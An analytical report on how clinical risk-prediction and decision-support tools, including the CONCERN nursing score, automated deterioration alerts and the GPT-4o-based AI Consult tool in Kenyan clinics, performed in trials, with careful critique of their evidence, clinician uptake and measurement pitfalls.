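At the end of the first trial, the team interviewed eight of the anesthesiologists and then surveyed all 57, of whom 53 replied. *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2016) identifies four barriers. Nausea was a low priority next to more dangerous complications. Decisions about preventing it were mostly intuitive, so a doctor had to stop and think to use a percentage. The percentage came with no suggested treatment. The model also did not account for the harms of the drugs, such as the effect of dexamethasone on a patient with diabetes.

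One doctor had used the numbers for a while and then stopped without knowing why. Another said, "I administered more prophylaxis and it did not change a thing."

Doctors who had worked with the score wanted a recommendation added and expected to follow it. Those who had not seen the score thought a recommendation would add little. The survey showed the same difference, although the team made that comparison only after seeing the interviews. If the difference is real, a survey before launch would have favored the score without a recommendation, which was the version that failed.

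The team also linked each doctor's survey answers to that doctor's prescribing, which most studies of staff opinion do not do. Doctors who had seen the prediction score were more favorable toward preventing nausea, but a doctor's attitude score, which ran from 1 to 53, was not associated with how many drugs the doctor gave (rate ratio 1.00, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.01). If the ratio applies to each point, the upper limit is still consistent with a doctor who scored 30 points higher giving about a third more drugs, so the result rules out only a strong link.

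### The case against directive tools

A recommendation saves effort by making part of the decision in advance, but it may leave out what matters most for a particular patient. Anna's 77% risk favors treatment, but if she also has diabetes or a heart-rhythm problem, one of the drugs may be a poor choice, and the nausea model accounts for neither condition. An anesthesiologist used to following the advice may stop checking for them, which is an example of automation bias. The Duke team warns that its six-month trial was too short to rule this out.

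Directive tools can also increase unnecessary treatment, depending on where the designers set the threshold. If a drug prevents a quarter of nausea, about five patients like Anna must take it for one to benefit, compared with 40 patients whose risk is 10%. *Postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a 2026 review, lists sparing low-risk patients unnecessary drugs as one purpose of risk scores. Yet Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital aiming to eliminate nausea would have to set lower thresholds and accept more drug use. Whether that is worthwhile depends on side effects, which the first trial did not actively monitor. Whoever sets a directive tool's threshold makes this trade-off once for everyone, whereas an assistive tool leaves each doctor to make it for each patient.

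Doctors also worry about liability. One anesthesiologist told the interviewers, "I am in charge and I am also responsible." A doctor who follows bad advice has still signed the order, but if a doctor overrides written advice and the patient does badly, the record will show that the doctor had been told what to do. The risk of overriding advice may push doctors to follow recommendations they would otherwise question. Showing only a score gives them partial protection, since a doctor who saw 77% and gave nothing would also have to explain why.

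These objections are serious when the action is a drug with real side effects and modest benefits. They apply much less to SHIELD-RT, even though its action was mandatory. Because of the score, the clinic had to assess the patient a second time each week, but the clinician still decided whether to order fluids, change a drug or do nothing. The main risk was a few wasted minutes for a patient who was already coming in for radiotherapy.

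## Warnings that a hospital patient is getting worse

Staff on a hospital ward can act on a warning within minutes because nurses are nearby and specialists can be reached by phone. In two large American studies of warning scores, fewer patients died when hospitals used the score. The CONCERN trial randomized hospital units, and patients were about a third less likely to die in the hospital if their care team could see the score. Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals before and after the hospitals began automatically alerting a response team to high scores, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. CONCERN's randomized design is much stronger, but it is hard to explain how showing staff the score, as a colored dot on a screen, prevented so many deaths.

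### What nurses' charting reveals

Most warning scores give points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast heart rate or low blood pressure. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) both work this way. But vital signs often change late. A nurse may notice hours earlier that a patient is paler or slightly confused, and will then check on that patient more often.

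CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), estimates risk from this change in behavior. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that counts 15 kinds of entry over the past 12 hours. These include measurements of five vital signs, comments on those measurements, notes, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. The model counts entries made at unusual times separately, and also uses 21 topics from nurses' notes. It does not use the values of the vital signs, so a heart rate of 60 counts the same as one of 140.

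Among the entries, extra breathing-rate counts and comments on oxygen levels are particularly strong signals. Breathing rate is the only vital sign that staff measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra count at 2 a.m. means that someone chose to go to the bedside and take it. A nurse's comment on oxygen levels can show that a patient needs more and more oxygen, even when the reading stays normal because the nurse keeps turning up the supply.

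In past records, a red (high-risk) CONCERN score was about as strong a sign of deterioration 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS was of deterioration 6 hours later. The widely repeated claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier comes from this comparison, which was made before the trial, but Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the lead of nearly two days as a finding of the trial. The 42-hour difference doesn't mean that staff typically get two days' notice.

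### A dot in the patient list

Nurses and physicians helped shape the tool through design sessions, focus groups and simulations. In the simulations, 17 nurses and six physicians worked through six invented cases. They liked that the score made nurses' concerns visible, but some worried that staff often enter data late. The team chose logistic regression, a relatively simple method, partly because clinicians wanted to understand the model.

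The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), describes a tool that shows a green, yellow or red dot beside each name in the patient list. It uses dots because the clinicians did not want alarms that interrupted them. The score behind the dot updates hourly, and an asterisk marks a recent change of color. Double-clicking the dot opens a page with the reasons for the score and its 72-hour trend. The tool doesn't recommend any action.

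The team limited warnings so that about 2% of patients would be red and either 10% or 20 to 25% would be yellow (the protocol gives different figures in different places). A 30-bed ward would then have a red patient on roughly three days in five and between three and eight yellow patients at any time. Rossetti and colleagues expected yellow warnings to matter most, because staff usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

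### Fewer deaths, more transfers to intensive care

The cluster-randomized trial ran in two health systems, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and NewYork-Presbyterian in New York. The protocol planned for 86 units, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that 74 took part. *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2025) reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters, 33,024 with the score and 27,869 with usual care.

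| Outcome | Reported change with CONCERN | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 35.6% lower risk | 0.64 |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk | 0.93 |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk | 1.25 |

All four differences were statistically significant. A ratio of 0.91 corresponds to a 9% shorter stay, so the 11.2% may come from a different calculation. Either reduction would be more than half a day if the average stay was about six days, as expected in the protocol.

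In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN (roughly 180 deaths) and 0.95% without it (roughly 265 deaths). That is one fewer death for every 250 encounters, or closer to one for every 300 after adjustment, which is still a large benefit for a tool that only displays information.

The rise in transfers to intensive care is harder to interpret. The protocol listed unanticipated transfers among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was meant to reduce. The increase could plausibly explain the lower death rate, because patients may have reached intensive care before it was too late, but this explanation was proposed after the results were known. Emergency admissions also rose in the Welsh PRISM trial, where the increase counted as a failure. CONCERN's increase is more reassuring because deaths fell.

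Hospitals that use CONCERN still need enough intensive care beds. Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt the tool.

### What staff did with the score

The protocol included plans to measure use from the software's logs and to survey clinicians about their understanding and trust. Columbia's announcement of the results gives no figures for use or workload. Without them, it is difficult to work out how the dot led to the lower death rate. The CLOT investigators could explain their result in this way because they had counted reviews and refusals.

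Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses and nine physicians and physician assistants who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. Some described it as a useful prompt. One physician said they would check the chart if the color was not green and, if the heart rate had risen, visit the patient and talk to the nurses. Another expected to rely on the score more at night, when covering unfamiliar patients.

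Others were less impressed. Although the tool is meant to improve communication, a physician assistant said that colleagues noticed the score but "we don't really talk about it," because it sometimes didn't match the patient's condition. Some clinicians, like the Utrecht anesthesiologists, wanted the score to come with a recommended action. The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, so respondents may have softened their criticism. None of the respondents worked in intensive care.

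The interviews make the trial's result more surprising. In Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, clinicians decided to screen for suicide at only 4% of visits when the warning did not interrupt them. CONCERN's dot did not interrupt anyone either, but it may have worked better because it sat in a list that several people consult throughout a shift, and because a nurse who was already worried could point to it. One nurse said a red score could be evidence when asking for more help. The score would be useful to that nurse for persuading a doctor, since it contains little that the nurse doesn't already know.

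### An automatic message to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, used the Epic Deterioration Index but did not rely on ward staff to notice the score. The index, which comes with the widely used Epic record system, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The Hospitalist describes it as a regression model that predicts a combined outcome of death, cardiopulmonary arrest, transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team, a group of staff with critical care skills who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse.

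The hospital system's chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, told Becker's Hospital Review how the system set up the alerts. A committee began checking the index at the main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted it because it fired too often. A score of 60 or more now triggers a red alert, which texts the response team the main reason for the score. The committee had the alerts bypass the bedside nurse and the patient's own doctor to spare them work and avoid delays. The whole system began using the alerts in March 2024, after pilots at four hospitals.

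Nahass and colleagues published their evaluation in NEJM AI in 2026. It included 23,132 high-risk patients, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results:

| Among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Hospital stays with a response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

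Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk and 24% lower before it, so differences between the patients in the two periods explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement. The adjusted reduction would lower the earlier death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

### What the before-and-after comparison cannot exclude

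Anything else that changed between the two periods could also have lowered the death rate. RWJBarnabas was still installing the Epic record system across its hospitals when it introduced the alerts. It also trained staff and added alerts inside the record. The researchers attribute the benefit to the whole program, so another hospital that used only the text messages might see a smaller benefit.

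The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, 122 more had a response team activation and 33 fewer ended in death. If the additional activations accounted for the whole drop in deaths, more than one in four of them would have had to prevent a death, which seems too many. Some patients who would have seen the team anyway may have benefited from seeing it sooner, but other changes probably also contributed.

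The definition of "high-risk" could also have affected the result. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 in the first period and 231 die. In the second period, staff record vital signs more often and catch brief abnormalities they would have missed before. As a result, another 330 patients reach 60 for an hour or two, and only 5% of them die. The death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment would correct some of this, but only if it accounted for how much milder the new patients' illnesses were.

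Deaths among all inpatients would be a better check, because the total does not depend on who reaches the threshold. Anderson reported in 2024 that inpatient mortality had fallen by 15% in the first six months. That is some evidence of a real improvement, but it is early and comes from another before-and-after comparison.

A randomized trial of such alerts is feasible. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) describes one with 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, where the software sent some patients' alerts to the response team and hid the others. A trial randomizing individual patients would need about 1,280 in each arm to have 80% power to detect a fall in mortality from 23.1% to 18.6%. That is far fewer patients in total than Nahass and colleagues studied.

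### The response team's extra work

Sending alerts to a response team spares the ward staff but adds to the team's work. If each extra activation took three people half an hour, 1,000 high-risk stays would require about 180 more hours of staff time. That is little time for saving 33 lives, or even five. The greater burden may fall on other patients, since response team members often leave their own patients in intensive care to answer a call.

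The number of activations also understates the work involved. The software was meant to alert the team about every patient who reached the threshold, but even after the change, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no activation. Someone presumably read the alerts for those patients and decided that a visit was unnecessary. Rutgers Health's summary gives no figures for this work or for the team's staffing.

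Repeated alerts about the same patient would add to the burden. A similar tool at Duke recalculates its score every 20 minutes, so a patient who stayed above the threshold all day could page staff 72 times. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation therefore silences alerts about a patient for six hours after each one, which reduces the maximum to about four a day.

The extra work can spread beyond a tool's main users, as it did with Sepsis Watch, an earlier tool at Duke. Response team nurses monitored the emergency department's patients remotely and phoned the physician when someone appeared to have sepsis. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians. The nurses were generally positive, though they sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a busy physician. The physicians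 were less enthusiastic, and one described every phone call as "completely disruptive to workflow." A survey of only the nurses, who were the main users, would have missed the physicians' views.

### Why a warning may work on the ward

At RWJBarnabas, the alert went to people whose job was already to assess patients who were getting worse. They could act without creating a new service, as Welsh GPs would have needed to do for many of their frail patients, or first persuading a skeptical colleague, as CLOT's hematologists had to do. A bedside visit takes minutes, and one prompted by a false alarm rarely harms the patient. The SHIELD-RT visits had the same advantages.

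Sepsis Watch also used a response team, but the emergency physician still had to agree before treatment could start. Some nurses found it hard to push for treatment with physicians they had never worked with. Whether a team can act without someone else's approval therefore seems to matter more than whether one exists.

This explanation fits the New Jersey program better than CONCERN, which did not assign the warning to anyone. In CONCERN, ward staff could already examine the patient, call for help or arrange a transfer. The score may have led them to act sooner, but the trial's main results don't show which step made the difference.

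### Could something other than the score explain CONCERN's result?

Staff on CONCERN units knew they had the tool. They also got about half an hour of training, and posters, pocket cards and local champions encouraged them to use it. Some of the benefit may have come from the attention this drew to deteriorating patients. The protocol included a final phase in which the team would hide the score again. If deaths on those units then rose, that would be stronger evidence that the benefit came from the display itself, although staff might keep some of the habits they had learned.

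Knowing about the score can affect decisions about transfer, discharge and sepsis testing, as well as where a patient dies, but it cannot change whether a patient has died. The protocol excluded hospice and palliative care patients but didn't specify what would happen to those who moved to such care during their stay. If the score prompted earlier conversations about dying, and the team then left those patients out of the analysis, the results would exaggerate the benefit. Leaving out about 130 deaths, from 33,024 encounters, would account for the whole unadjusted difference, though a number that high is unlikely. Deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred, would be a safer measure.

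Wards in the same hospital also compete for intensive care beds. If wards with the CONCERN score sent more patients to intensive care, patients on wards without it may have waited longer for a bed. Those patients would then have done worse because of the trial, making CONCERN look more effective than it would be if every ward had it.

A tool can look helpful or harmful depending on the outcome chosen. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested alerts from the same Epic index on four wards of one hospital, with a set procedure for nurses and physicians to follow together. It compared patients on either side of the alert threshold, who should be similar apart from the alert. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in a combined outcome of response team activations, transfers to intensive care and cardiopulmonary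 arrests. This study counted activations as a bad outcome, but in New Jersey they were the intended response. If they had counted as a bad outcome there too, the rise from 25.3% to 37.5% would have counted against the New Jersey program.

For the same reason, the index's accuracy is hard to judge once its alerts trigger activations. An activation is one of the events the index predicts, so an alert that summons the team counts as a correct prediction.

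### When staff know that their charting is scored

A score calculated from a patient's record can also change what staff write in it. Suppose CONCERN turns yellow for a patient and the physician asks for vital signs every two hours instead of every four. Staff then record six sets of measurements over the next 12 hours instead of three. The model may count the extra entries as a sign of worry and keep the rating yellow, even if every measurement is normal. A green rating could have the opposite effect if it reassured staff and led them to check less often.

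Nurses can also change their charting to make the score match their own judgment. Some told Schwartz and colleagues that they had done this or would do it. One had tried to enter more of what the model used, but the score did not always change, and the nurse wondered whether they were "not putting it in the right comment boxes." CONCERN was supposed to need no extra documentation, so this adds unplanned work and could also make the score less accurate.

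It may be fine for a worried nurse to deliberately turn a patient's dot red. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, suggests that encouraging nurses to show their worry this way could make the tool more effective. But if the tool works by letting nurses signal worry, a button marked "I am worried" would be simpler. Some existing scores ask nurses to record their worry directly, but CONCERN's developers avoided this because it adds to documentation.

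Gleason also points out that charting habits differ between units and nurses, and that busy nurses may enter measurements late. CONCERN could therefore underestimate risk on the shifts when patients most need attention. Nurses at a hospital that buys the tool may also chart differently from those in Boston and New York.

Scores based on other data have similar problems. A Duke emergency physician complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The tool was responding to the physician's own suspicion of infection, so the call interrupted the physician without providing new information.

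Updating a model after launch can make its predictions worse. If staff rescue many of the patients whose dots turn red, heavy charting will often precede recovery in the new records. A model retrained on those records could then link heavy charting, which reflects nurses' worry, to a lower risk. The CONCERN protocol planned to update the model during the trial, so this risk is a practical one.

A hospital can check whether displaying a score changes the model's inputs by counting chart entries per patient on wards with and without the display. If charting increases only where staff can see the score, the inputs have changed. The extra measurements may still be welcome. Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, describes a study of deterioration and sepsis scores that began in February 2026 and aims to include 150,000 participants. The study's primary outcome is how quickly staff measure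 vital signs after a score rises. Faster checks would show that staff had noticed the warning, but the study would need other outcomes to show whether the extra nursing work helped patients.

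## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care: staff approval, fewer errors and unchanged patient outcomes

AI Consult is a large-language-model tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible errors. It does not estimate a patient's risk, but this report includes it because researchers studied how much staff used it, whether they made fewer errors with it, and whether their patients did better.

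Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. The officers liked AI Consult and wrote better notes with it, but a randomized trial of 9,691 patients found no clear change in how often treatment failed.

### Green, yellow and red messages

The first version, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs by itself. Each time a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the notes so far to the model and displays one of three responses:

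- Green is a check mark and means the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell and means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original plan.

Penda worked out many details by watching clinicians use the tool. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda added the green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning was coming. Incomplete patient histories had triggered too many red pop-ups, so Penda relaxed the rules on them, but missing vital signs still trigger one.

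### The first version: popular but often ignored

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 258,106 visits from February to September 2024 and the views of 42 staff. PATH, a global health nonprofit, led the study, and some of its authors worked for Penda. Use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the eight months. Staff strongly preferred a short summary to longer feedback.

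Seven of the staff recalled early skepticism or fear, including fear that the tool would replace them. Training and support from colleagues helped change their minds. Thirteen said the tool saved time they would have spent seeking a colleague's opinion, while nine thought it could lengthen visits. Others complained of slow internet and of advice to use drugs that Kenyan clinics could not get. The tool had also misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

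Some clinicians pressed the button only for difficult cases. This saves time, but a clinician who is confidently wrong about a simple case will not ask for help. Obong'o and colleagues recommend tools that run automatically, as the second version does.

Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Their notes suggest they were much less enthusiastic than those ratings imply. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the clinician had asked for the longest form of feedback. The clinician changed nothing in response in 62% of those visits. In 362 visits, the tool gave helpful advice about a risk in the notes, but the clinician kept to the risky plan.

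The reviewers judged 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly followed 67 of those (58%). In the 547 visits where the original notes contained a risk, changes prompted by the tool reduced it in only 118 (22%). The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice, but the two percentages are not really comparable. A later audit of the most serious cases found that in most of them the tool had failed to correct something the clinician had already written. Clinicians "followed" such advice by leaving their notes unchanged, which they did in most visits anyway.

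### Fewer errors after an active rollout

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the second version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

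| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14 during the main period. These figures imply that, by the panel's standards, clinicians made treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

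The main period began on March 1, when Penda started actively promoting the tool. Managers had noticed during the first month that clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved them only slightly more often than clinicians who could not. They chose one figure to track, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and told each clinician their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers praised clinicians who used the tool well and taught them all to write notes during the visit, because an alert that appears after the patient has collected the drugs comes too late.

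The share of visits with an unresolved red alert started at 35% to 40% in both groups. It fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Coaching probably caused much of this drop, but Penda had also fixed slow software and adjusted the alerts during the first month. The larger reductions in errors after March 1 are weaker evidence that coaching helped, because the intervals for treatment errors overlap and the reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller. The study tested the software together with a campaign to promote it.

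Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any field produced a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid red alerts.

In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents with the tool said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Another 21 clinicians with the tool did not respond. Favorable surveys are also weak evidence, as the section on the Kenyan newborn score explains. The written comments were more mixed. One clinician got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

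Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Penda also reviewed two deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software, running in the background, logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant with low oxygen died after a visit with a clinician who had the tool, at a time when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Neither death shows how the tool affects death rates, but the first illustrates the risk of hiding alerts from clinicians.

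AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI funded this study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know about the tool, which makes bias in their ratings less likely.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes. Researchers from Kenya and Britain led the trial, the Gates Foundation funded it and PATH sponsored it. Two authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

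The team randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew which officers had the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

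Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult.

The control group already had experience with the tool. All the clinics had used the first version in 2024, and the trial began four days after the rollout of the second version ended. Penda had just over 100 clinical officers, so many must have been in both studies. If the trial assigned them to groups afresh, about half of its control group had recently worked with AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. Any lessons they remembered would make the tool look less effective.

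### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw odds ratio for treatment failure is 1.08, slightly unfavorable to the tool, while the adjusted one favors it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead gives the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and does not mention that more patients with the tool had a treatment failure.

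The two arms had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the arm with the tool and 401 in the arm without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. All of an officer's patients went into the same arm, so a few busy officers could put most of a clinic's patients in one arm. This matters if patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, regardless of what the officer does.

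An invented example with two clinics shows how the results can reverse:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic. But most patients with the tool attend Clinic A, where treatment fails more often, so the combined figures make the tool look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic gives the right answer.

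The trial's model did something similar by allowing each clinic and each clinical officer to have a different underlying failure rate. This also limits the influence of any officer with many patients and an unusually high or low failure rate, who can greatly affect the raw totals.

The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but its interval still includes no effect and doesn't account for the possibility that the model describes the clinics or officers badly. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

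A future trial could reduce the problem by randomizing officers within each clinic, as Penda did in its earlier rollout. Some of the problem would remain because officers sometimes move between clinics and some see far more patients than others.

### Patient satisfaction and consultation time

Of the 826 patients who answered a satisfaction survey after their visit, about half had seen an officer with the tool. The median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the odds of high satisfaction were similar (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.70 to 1.49). This eases the worry that officers would look at alerts instead of the patient. In 2024, one clinician credited the tool's first version with a rise in Penda's patient satisfaction scores, but those scores had no comparison group.

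Patient satisfaction is a poor measure of whether care was correct. Patients can judge whether an officer listened and explained the next steps, but most cannot tell whether they needed an antibiotic. In Penda's earlier rollout, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients wanted medicine whether or not they needed it. A tool that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care while making patients less satisfied.

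The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms of the trial. The middle half of consultations took 8 to 17 minutes with the tool and 7 to 17 without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Of the patients surveyed, 95% thought their consultation was the right length.

The earlier rollout found a much larger difference, with a median of 16.4 minutes per visit for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without it. At Penda's 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes each would take about 57 hours of clinicians' time daily. Most of the extra time came in visits where the model ran many checks and clinicians went back to change their notes. By the time of the trial, clinicians may have become faster at these revisions or, without the same coaching, spent less time on them. The two studies may also have measured time differently.

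Consultation time should be judged together with quality of care, because a longer visit can mean a more careful examination but also a longer wait for the next patient. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

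The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, even though officers acted on more than three-quarters of the alerts, which looks good by the usual measure of acceptance. Officers followed none of the advice in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed at least part of it. For example, if an alert recommends measuring a child's oxygen level and stopping an unnecessary antibiotic, an officer who only measures the oxygen has partly followed the advice, but the child still gets the antibiotic.

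Physicians in the American sepsis experiment often did well when they adjusted the AI's recommendations, but those recommendations were frequently poor. Most of AI Consult's red alerts, by contrast, were sound.

### Better notes as a stand-in for better care

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, 1.71 times for treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. All three differences were highly statistically significant. The University of Birmingham describes these results as better clinical decision-making.

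More specific measures of care did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Officers diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults checked with the tool and 5.5% of those checked without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, but the results do not support the large improvement in the ratings.

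Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient in an analysis the team added after seeing the data, while the model cost 4 cents. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

Ratings based on notes can miss errors. If an officer never looks in a child's ear, the notes won't mention an ear infection, and a reviewer can't tell that anything is missing. AI Consult also encourages officers to write more, and a fuller explanation can make the same decision look better. In the 2025 rollout, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

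The physicians in that rollout often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows how uncertain each judgment was, though the disagreement would not by itself favor either group. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with 21.5% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1, compared with 12.7% according to the physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that language models may give better ratings to notes that another language model has helped to shape.

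In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking notes reflect better care, using a different language-model tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and then revised it after reading the model's feedback. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. A software error revealed the order of the plans in the first weeks, so this comparison covers only 491 patients.

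The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were consistent with the examining doctors' assessment. The feedback led health workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for urinary infection and anemia that came back negative. It did not help them find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

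This is strong evidence that reviewers can prefer certain notes even when the care they describe is no better. It doesn't prove that the same happened at Penda. The Nigerian health workers had narrower training than clinical officers, and they may have been less careful because they knew nobody would carry out their plans. But a team testing a tool like AI Consult should have a second clinician examine at least some patients, instead of relying on notes alone.

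### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer treatment failures

Even if the reduction in errors was real, it might not have shown up in the trial's main outcome. Most of Penda's patients had short illnesses, such as colds and other infections, that often get better even with the wrong treatment or none. In the 2025 rollout, physicians found a treatment error in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of patients who answered the follow-up call still felt unwell after eight days. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed in that time.

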